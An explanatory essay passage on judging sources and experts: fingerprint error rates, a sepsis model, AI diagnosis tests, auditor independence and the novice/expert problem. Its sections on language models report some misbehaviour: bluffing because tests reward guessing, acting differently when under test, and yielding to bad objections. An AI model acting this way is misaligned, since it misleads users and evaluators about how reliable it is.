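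*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large test of fingerprint examiners. The FBI helped to pay for it and employed two of its four authors. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, calls it a black box study because it measured whether examiners' conclusions were right and ignored how they reached them. The team recruited 169 practising examiners, with a median of ten years' experience, and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair set a latent print, the often smudged mark that a finger leaves on an object, beside a clean reference print. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 paired similar prints from different fingers, which the researchers found by searching a database of 58 million people.

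In one test, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly excluded a match 7.5% of the time. A declared match therefore deserved much more trust than an exclusion, which fits a profession that regards false accusation as the worse mistake. Examiners also knew little about their own records. In the test, 85% made at least one false exclusion, although 65% had said they were not aware of making any since training.

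The test established little about any individual examiner. Each saw an average of only 33 pairs from different fingers, so by the rule of three, an examiner who made no false identifications could still have a false-positive rate of about 9%. The 0.1% figure is the rate for the group, but a defendant would want to know the rate for the person who examined the print in his case. Ulery and colleagues say that individual false-positive rates were too low for them to measure precisely.

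No two examiners made the same false identification, which suggests that a second examiner would have caught all six. But the second examiner would need to work without knowing what the first concluded. Examiners also sometimes changed their own answers. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) reports that 72 of them, retested seven months later, repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive".

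The databases have since grown, and a search of a larger database turns up closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, using prints from the FBI's newer search system. They gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different ones. The examiners did not know the proportions, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance*. Of the 11,394 responses to pairs from different fingers, 0.2% were false identifications, and of the 2,830 responses to true matches, 4.2% were false exclusions. The feared rise in false identifications did not appear, and one participant made more than half of those that occurred.

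Both studies tested people who knew they were taking a test, and most of those in the first had volunteered. Neither included the extra checks that a laboratory may apply before it reports a result. Performance in real casework could therefore be worse or better than in these studies.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners may decline to decide. In the successor study they called 17.5% of the true matches inconclusive and 12.9% of the pairs from different fingers, and they set aside a further sixth or so because the latent print was too poor to compare. The error rate depends heavily on what one does with the inconclusive answers. Leaving out the prints that were too poor, the successor's figures give these rates:

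| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 0.2% | 5% |
| Left out altogether | 0.3% | 6% |
| Counted as errors | 16% | 26% |

Critics say that the usual treatment of inconclusive decisions makes examiners look more reliable than they are. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka said that a similar study of handwriting experts had "effectively counted them as correct". Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that the study's rates of errors and correct decisions count inconclusive decisions as neither. The fingerprint researchers add that there is a true answer to whether two prints came from the same source, but not to whether they hold enough information to decide.

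That defence is partly fair, but an examiner can avoid errors by rarely reaching a decision. One participant in the 2011 study made no false exclusions, but identified only 16% of the true matches and excluded only 5% of the pairs from different fingers. An error rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the rate of decisions.

A juror can avoid the dispute by treating "inconclusive" as a third answer with its own likelihood ratio. In the successor study, an identification was about 300 times as common for true matches as for pairs from different fingers (62.6% against 0.2%). An exclusion was about 17 times as common for different fingers as for true matches. "Inconclusive" was only 1.4 times as common for true matches, so it should barely change the juror's estimate. The starting odds still matter. If a database search produces a candidate who has a 1 in 40 chance of being the source,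 an identification raises that chance to about 89%, well below the FBI's "100%".

Examiners may say "inconclusive" more readily in a test than at work, and the likelihood ratios do not correct for this. If so, examiners will make mistakes in real investigations on some of the kinds of hard cases they call inconclusive in the test, and the measured error rate does not include those mistakes.

### A warning system that did worse outside

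The Epic sepsis model shows how a source's past accuracy can fail to predict its accuracy on new cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis.

Epic reported that the model's "area under the curve" was between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, checked the model on 38,455 stays there and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis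 cases.

Some of the same researchers later gave probable reasons for the gap in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reproducing their suspicions. Epic had also compared its predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria, whereas the Michigan team defined sepsis by infection and failing organs. Finally, what the model had learned from the hospitals where Epic developed it did not fully hold at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's figure ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests. A hospital could not have known from the developer's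 number where in that range its own result would fall.

Epic's second version, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients, did better. The developer reported 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital visits. This time the findings broadly supported the developer's figures. However, the same score means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model separated patients best, only 20% of those it flagged went on to develop sepsis. The model separated patients less well at Oregon Health & Science University, but 26% of its alerts there were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common. On the developer's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed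 sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025. A good result for the second version tells their patients nothing.

### What simulated patients can show

A developer can make the test more like the real work. Existing medical tests for AI mostly present a neat summary and several possible answers. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), quotes Dominic King of Microsoft AI as saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's researchers, who published their study in *Science* in October 2026, instead gave their system a brief opening description and had it ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. A language model with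 access to the rest of the case file responded to these requests.

The diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Korean reporter Park (2026) writes in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") that general physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On cases from a database of emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its work-ups also cost less than the physicians'.

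This is good evidence that the system finds unusual diseases far more often than a generalist does when both can request information from the same case file. But the size of its advantage depends on which doctors it is compared with and what they can use. Letting the doctors look things up reduced the advantage from nearly four times to a little over two. Park also reports a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, neither of which took part.

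The hard cases can't be used to measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who is well, because journals do not publish puzzles about healthy patients. This false-positive rate may matter more than the 83% in an ordinary clinic, where most people with a headache have nothing serious. The patients are also simulated by a language model that holds the case file. When the system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result. Unless it has been designed to, the model also doesn't omit details that a real patient might forget or withhold, such as when the pain began or how much they drink. EconoTimes (2026) notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare any better.

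In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published experiments that included past cases from the emergency department. An OpenAI model often did better than doctors, as Michigan Public (2026) reports in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. In one case, it correctly identified a history of lupus as the likely explanation for the patient's problem. These cases reflect the mix of illnesses that patients bring to an emergency department, but someone had already examined the patients and written down what seemed important. Microsoft plans to test its own system at Beth Israel on ranking patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency. That test will give better evidence of how well a system works in waiting rooms than more journal cases would.

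### Language models and the reward for guessing

A language model's accuracy on factual questions depends just as much on which questions it is asked. The best model did well on the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, but open-ended questions about obscure facts are harder. In November 2025 the firm Artificial Analysis asked leading models 6,000 difficult questions, which they had to answer from memory. The most accurate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got just over half of them right. Of the questions it didn't get right, it declined to answer only about one in eight and answered the rest wrongly. Newer models need to be tested separately, as Epic's second version did.

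A model that rarely declines to answer will mislead its users unless it also indicates how likely each answer is to be right. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it had been trained only to predict text, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The gap grew to 7.4 points after the further training that turned it into a helpful assistant.

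In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame much of language models' guessing on the tests used to evaluate them. They argue that some error is unavoidable in a model that has only learned to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes a true rare date from a plausible false one. A model could still say "I don't know", but most of the leading tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average a tenth of a point by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Because developers compete on these tests, they end up selecting models that guess.

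OpenAI reported results for two of its models on one set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, but anyone who had to act on the answers would prefer the newer one because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

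The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model the price of a mistake. The test states a level of confidence *t*, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and takes away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and it pays to answer only when one is more than 75% sure. They want this rule in the main tests, because a few special tests for honesty would carry little weight against all the others that reward bluffing.

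The argument about incentives is convincing, and it applies equally to a student sitting an exam. It explains less about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A poorly calibrated model will answer questions it should skip under any scoring rule, and a very heavy penalty for wrong answers would make a model decline nearly every question, much like the fingerprint examiner who hardly ever reached a decision.

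### Selected cases, leaked questions and luck

Someone who chooses which answers go into the record can make almost any source look good. A pundit, for example, may mention the one crash he predicted correctly and leave out the four he predicted that never happened. Selection can also make a good source look bad. The philosopher Alice Huang mentions a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions and so has a worse record than less able colleagues. An evaluator can avoid both errors by deciding which questions will count before anyone knows the answers, and then counting all of them.

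Leaked questions are a particular danger with language models, which learn from a large part of everything in print. The journal cases in Microsoft's test had all appeared in print, so a model might have remembered a diagnosis it seemed to work out. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers kept back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished their design. Most of these came out after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the others. That is a strong answer to the suspicion of memory. (Some AI systems also behave differently when they are under test, which new questions do not cure.)

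Luck is harder to notice, because the chance that someone gets a perfect score by luck grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 1,000 people predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins, and one expert who is right 90% of the time predicts them too. Each coin-tosser has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will. The expert has only a 35% chance. If all you know about someone is that they got all ten right, the odds are nearly three to one that they are a coin-tosser. The same problem arises when a company tries hundreds of versions of a model on one test and advertises the best. A simple remedy is to test the winner on ten new questions, because a coin-tosser again has only a one in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

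### Experts who follow one another's records

Huang argues in *Track Records* that these problems would persist even if everyone could see everyone's complete and correctly marked record. In her computer model, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a bent coin lands heads. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, and some update more carelessly than others. Everyone can see everyone else's Brier score, which measures how well they have predicted the tosses so far.

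When the scientists rely only on their own tosses, their records gradually show who has the most accurate opinion. Huang then also lets each scientist move partway towards the average opinion of those with the best records. Over 600 runs, the community became less accurate, and the scientists with the best records were much less likely to be the ones who were right.

Early on, some scientists have good records by luck. The others follow them, and soon nearly everyone holds similar opinions, some of them wrong. Even a long record is then little help in telling scientists apart. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% and another who says 72% will get almost the same score. It would take about 8,000 tosses to distinguish the difference from chance, even if both predicted the same tosses.

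Waiting helped most. The scientists became much more accurate when they ignored one another for the first 50 tosses and only then began to follow the best records. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped a little, but it meant they sometimes listened to poor judges. Huang grants that real scientists often can't wait, because experiments are expensive and nobody can ignore a famous result. She suggests that something similar may have happened in psychology, where early findings on "priming", the idea that slight cues change behaviour, attracted a large following before other researchers failed to reproduce them.

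This model is simple, and a rival model by Bruner and Holman has a more optimistic result. In their model, scientists learn slowly, by trial and error, whom to consult and how many people to consult, and the community ends up relying on its most reliable members. Huang attributes much of the difference to this slow learning, which gives track records time to become informative before everyone acts on them.

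Her result supports scoring the answer each expert gives before hearing the others when compiling a record. If you score only the answers they give after conferring, an expert who copies another may earn the same marks, and you won't be able to tell which of them can answer well without the other.

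## Choosing between experts whose answers you cannot check

A crack opens in the wall of your house. One engineer says the foundations are sinking and you need to strengthen them. Another says the clay under the house has shrunk in a dry summer and the crack will close by spring. You know nothing about soil, and you have no record of either engineer's past answers. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two people claiming expertise deserves more belief, without first becoming an expert.

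Scientists can judge one another more easily than novices can judge them. A physicist can compare a colleague's claims with what she already believes about physics. A novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to make that comparison.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines expertise by truth, so a person can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert. An expert has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. An expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject and Jones avoids a few of them, he is still not an expert.

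Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the evidence and the competing views thoroughly but may be wrong about the main question. Both of your engineers may be experts in this sense, though at most one of them is right about your wall.

A novice can't apply the definition directly, since that would require knowing which beliefs are true. But novices can judge the truth of some expert statements from personal knowledge. Goldman calls these statements exoteric and the rest esoteric. "The crack is wider at the top" is exoteric because you can look, while "The roots of the oak have dried out the clay" is esoteric for you, even though you understand every word. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so you can seldom check the argument yourself. Goldman therefore suggests five kinds of indirect evidence: how the experts argue, who agrees with them,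 who vouches for them, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right.

### Performance in debate

Suppose the two engineers debate in front of you. Whenever the first gives evidence that the foundations are sinking, the second has an answer, but when the second gives his own evidence, the first changes the subject. You can't tell whether the second engineer's answers are correct, but Goldman thinks you may infer that this engineer probably knows more, because that would explain why he always has an answer. You would then believe him because of how he debates, rather than because of the evidence about the soil that convinced him.

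This evidence is easy to fake, as Goldman recognises. A well-coached witness can seem better informed than a real expert, and the legal scholar Scott Brewer warns that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. If real experts can answer a technical objection on the spot 90% of the time and impostors only 30%, a ready answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the impostors have rehearsed and can answer 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1. You might therefore ask a question nobody would have rehearsed, such as why the crack runs beside the window instead of through it, and then ask the other engineer what they think of the answer.

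### Agreement and credentials

If you call in nine more engineers and seven side with the second, that is further evidence for his view, provided they didn't all get it from the same source. But Goldman warns against following a group just because it is larger, since the smaller one may contain better judges who depend less on one another. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists, who he assumes rely more on their leaders' opinions. Anyone can inflate the numbers by collecting signatures from people who know little about the subject. You can detect this by asking who signed and whether they have studied the question.

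Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners are satisfied that a student has mastered their methods and knows what they consider the basic facts. A degree is therefore only as good as the examiners' own knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. You can expose an invented degree by calling the university. It is easier to miss that a real degree is in the wrong subject, so it also helps to check what the expert studied.

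### Interests and biases

If the first engineer's firm sells foundation repairs and the second earns the same whatever you decide, you have a reason to prefer the second. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, you learn little when a company-funded study doesn't criticise the company's drug, because such studies hardly ever do. An unfavourable one would be more informative. Likewise, the engineer who sells repairs is more credible when he advises against a repair than when he recommends one.

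A sponsor can hide its influence by funding research that is perfectly sound. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for studies of real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader who checked each study for mistakes might find none, so it helps to ask who chose the question as well as who paid. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to notice. Researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract grants, and then everyone qualified to correct them has the same incentive. (Auditors have conflicts of interest too, which the next section discusses.)

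### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. They can help even when the novice could not judge an expert's past statements at the time, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. His example is the claim that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can judge this today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can conclude that she has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is.

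You can sometimes judge a repair without knowing how to do it. If someone mends your air conditioner, you can feel whether cold air comes out afterwards. Success is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers, because a guess is less likely to be right. Someone who guesses will often get a yes-or-no question right, but could not land a spacecraft on the moon by guessing the steps.

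The second engineer already made this kind of prediction when he said the crack would close by spring. If it is safe to wait, you can make a pencil mark on each side of the crack and measure the distance between them every month. One success is only modest evidence that he is a good engineer, but you also learn something about your wall. If he has made similar predictions for ten earlier clients, you can ask all of them what happened.

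An expert can fake a good track record by making vague predictions, such as that a wall "may move a little", or by leaving out failures. Written, dated predictions that state what would prove them wrong prevent both. It is harder to catch an expert who claims to fix problems that never existed. The philosopher Neil Levy points out that if your new brake pads work well, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed them.

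A few experts with proven records can help you judge many others. If an engineer whose predictions have come true trains a student or recommends a colleague, you have some reason to trust that person too. Credentials then rest on a record that a novice has been able to check, although some good engineers are bad teachers. Goldman admits that checking records is often impractical. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the past predictions of two expert witnesses.

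### When to trust an expert's hunch

Sometimes an expert offers only a strong feeling. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had long studied people with excellent intuition, expected to disagree. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

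Nurses who care for very sick newborn babies can meet both conditions when they judge whether a baby is developing a dangerous infection. The infection produces early signs, and a nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing the infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

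Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A trader can therefore have thirty years of practice and feedback and still find little to learn. Some traders will do well by luck and become very confident. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class, because Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

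Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Anyone who tracked his predictions would have thought him a brilliant diagnostician. An engineer who strengthens the foundations of every cracked house has a milder form of this problem, since he never learns which houses would have been fine without the work.

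The two conditions may hold for only part of someone's work. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but poor at judging whether its shares are cheap. The analyst's confidence is a bad guide to which judgments to trust, because people cannot reliably tell a skilled hunch from a mistaken one by how it feels. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he could foresee how each would perform. He continued to feel this even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

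Where the cues are weak, you may do better to look for a formula than for a better expert. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat professionals in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in only eight. The formulas were still often wrong, but they were consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days.

### Whether using the evidence takes expertise

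A novice can ask an expert how many similar cases he has seen and how soon he found out whether he was right. But it may take an expert to judge whether a field is regular enough to learn from. Tetlock needed about fifteen years to find out how badly the political forecasters predicted.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes this objection to all of Goldman's criteria. You can't judge a debate properly unless you know whether the rebuttals were sound, and without that knowledge you will reward the better speaker. To judge a consensus, you need to know whether its members depend on one another too much. Scientists have to rely on one another a great deal, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory without specializing in it. How much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, so only someone who knows the field well can say when there is too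 much.

Levy finds the other criteria no easier to use. Critics can say that mainstream scientists have interests too, since they need grants and want prestige. Persistent disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of campaigners who cast doubt on mainstream science. Even past results may be in dispute. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, so a novice has little hope of working out whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm.

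Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on questions in someone else's field. Levy argues that if we should distrust a virologist's verdict on the economics of lockdowns, we should trust a novice's verdict even less. He thinks a novice who chooses between experts who disagree is giving such a verdict.

He doesn't conclude that novices can learn nothing from experts. He thinks we use Goldman's criteria to extend trust we already have, for example from a university to its professors. If you start by trusting the wrong institutions, careful checking will lead you to the wrong professors. Some evidence suggests that people already check. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess what they hear. Mercier finds that people consider a source's past performance, its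 incentives and whether the majority agrees, much as Goldman recommends. The paper adds that novices vary widely in how well they do this. So reminding people to check credentials may not help much if they already do so and trust the wrong ones.

The objection is strongest for long-running public controversies. Levy observes that disputes tend not to last when the experts' track records are easy to assess. That seems right, but it also means the criteria work in many ordinary cases that never become famous. You can see whether the crack in your wall has closed without trusting a university, a journal or either engineer. If trust can begin with observations like this one, it does not always have to depend on earlier trust.

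Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, suggests treating experts as advisers, whose testimony you weigh along with everything else you know. Even when you can't tell which adviser is more reliable, you can often tell which one explains the matter more clearly and answers your questions. Lackey prefers this to a view that Linda Zagzebski developed from the work of Joseph Raz, on which an expert is an authority whose word should replace your own reasons. On that view, picking the wrong expert is a disaster.

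In Lackey's example, a cancer specialist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her, without giving details. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda cannot answer the patient's questions about it. Asking questions is a good way to discover that someone is only passing on another person's opinion, but it is a weaker guide to which of two well-informed people is right, since a charming quack may explain things better than a surgeon. Lackey agrees that an adviser must also be reliable, so people who cannot check the answers still have to judge reliability some other way.

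### A test on climate change

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ordinary people can judge experts even in a bitter public dispute. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011), she sets out criteria that someone with a high school education and access to the web can use. The first is expertise, which ranks laypeople lowest, then scientists in other fields, then those who publish research on the question, and finally the leaders of the field. The second is honesty, which is in doubt if someone, for example, quotes others out of context. The third is willingness to answer critics. The novice then checks whether the people who meet these criteria agree, and suspends judgment if they don't.

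Her third criterion improves on Goldman's idea of judging a debate, because it doesn't reward polish. She imagines someone who says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind legs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The first speaker repeats that there are no such fossils. You need no knowledge of fossils to see that he hasn't answered. But he would have passed this test if he had falsely claimed that two of the animals were reptiles, so the test is better at detecting people who ignore an objection than people who invent a reply to it.

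Anderson tested her criteria on the claim that human activity is warming the planet, using mainly Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. One survey found that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signatories claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed such doctorates and found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. The petition came with a report made to look like an article from the National Academy of Sciences' journal, with a false volume number.

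She also looked at the dispute over a 1998 study that found a steep recent rise in temperatures. The National Academy of Sciences found some errors in the study but confirmed its main result. One of the original researchers published a corrected version, and other scientists got similar results by different methods. Opponents ignored all of this and went on calling the study a fraud.

Levy can reply that people who distrust the Academy will not be persuaded by its investigation. They may also say that journals reject dissenting papers because of groupthink. He has a point about the 1998 study, because a novice has to take the Academy's word that the errors did not matter. The petition supports Anderson better. The figures for degrees come from the signatories themselves, so a novice can see, without trusting the other side, that few of the 31,072 were climate experts. This removes one argument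 against the consensus, though it doesn't prove that the planet is warming.

Anderson admits that many people who could make such checks do not. The share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She puts part of the blame on people's values and cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors, and quoted the authors as saying that global warming posed either a high or a low risk. These are the shares who agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert:

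| Participants' values | Author says the risk is high | Author says the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and community-minded | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

These results count against Levy's view that all sides already use the criteria about as well as they can. The credentials were equally strong, yet many people's view of an author depended on the author's conclusion. It can be rational to doubt someone who says something you find improbable, as the stranger with the mushroom showed. But a sensible precaution is to decide what qualifications you want before you hear anyone's conclusion.

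Levy would rather improve the signals of expertise than people's ability to read them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and governments found ways to vouch for the quality of goods. He thinks we need similar institutions to make reliable experts easier to recognise, though he worries about giving anyone too much power to decide who counts as one.

### When the expert is an AI system

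Suppose you describe the crack to a chatbot, and it gives a clear explanation and answers every objection within seconds. From a person, this would be some evidence of knowledge, because it usually takes years of study to talk that way about foundations. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so its fluency has a likelihood ratio close to 1. You can test this by asking in a new conversation for the best case for the opposite conclusion. If that case is equally convincing, you shouldn't rely on how convincing the first one was.

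Two of the replies to Levy also work less well for chatbots. A chatbot rarely ignores an objection, so it will usually pass Anderson's test. You learn more by raising an objection that you know is bad. If the chatbot gives in to bad objections as readily as to good ones, its agreement is no evidence that an objection is good. Lackey's good adviser is clear, patient and attentive to your concerns, but a chatbot can be all of these and still give the wrong answer.

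Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether users can tell from an AI system's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible responses. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and were right 55% and 50% of the time, respectively. A version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions and was right 63% of the time.

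The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence scores did. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the certainty of the wording matched the model's own confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

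Some of the overestimation may have come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so participants who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions cannot explain why longer explanations were more convincing. The models are also old, and newer ones answer such questions more accurately. Still, the length effect comes from how readers judge answers, and they may well be just as impressed by a long answer from a newer model.

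The rest of Goldman's list also needs care when the expert is a chatbot. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many mistakes. High exam scores are a kind of credential, but a model that passes a written engineering exam may still be bad at judging a wall from your description. A chatbot's seller benefits if you trust the chatbot and keep using it, whether or not its advice was good.

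That leaves the track record, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest where to expect a good one. They wrote about human intuition, so applying their conditions to AI models is only an analogy. A developer who trains a model to write programs can run each program and see at once whether it works, which resembles the nurse's situation. Nobody can give a model such feedback on political events thirty years away. Cracked walls are somewhere in between, because they follow physical laws but few people record what happens to them afterwards. You could ask the chatbot how wide each engineer's theory implies the crack will be in March, check that both engineers accept the predictions, and then measure the crack yourself.

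## Choosing an auditor with reason to tell the truth

Suppose the cracked house belongs to someone else and you are thinking of buying it. The seller gives you a report in which a surveyor calls the foundations sound. Instead of judging the foundations yourself, you now have to judge the surveyor, who may be incompetent or dishonest. An auditor is a second source, so an audit at first only moves the problem of trust from one source to another.

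An audit helps if the auditor is easier to trust than the source being audited, and that depends a good deal on who arranged the audit. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a house's foundations are sinking. A careful surveyor misses sinking foundations 10% of the time and raises a false alarm about sound ones just as often, so a clean report from one lowers the chance to 10%. But if half the surveyors in town will write a clean report for anyone who pays, and you don't know which kind you have, the chance falls only to 37%. If the seller knows which surveyors those are and hires one, a clean report leaves the chance at 50%.

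Shopping around weakens a report even when every surveyor is honest. A seller might consult three careful surveyors and show you a clean report if any of them writes one. If the surveyors err independently, the chance that the foundations are sinking despite the clean report is 21%, about twice what it would be if you had picked one surveyor yourself.

### Five decisions about an audit

An auditor is independent if it does not gain from a favourable finding or lose from an unfavourable one. This depends mostly on who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor, who checks its work, and who decides what it may publish. If the seller controls all of this, a surveyor who finds a problem may lose the fee and the next job, and the buyer may never see the report.

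An auditor can also be too keen to find fault. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that AI companies in the United States and China review each other's models. A rival gains from an unfavourable finding, so its criticism deserves some suspicion. Its praise would be very convincing because it goes against the rival's own interest, as when an engineer who sells repairs advises against one.

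### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these decisions comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons to measure the pollution. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

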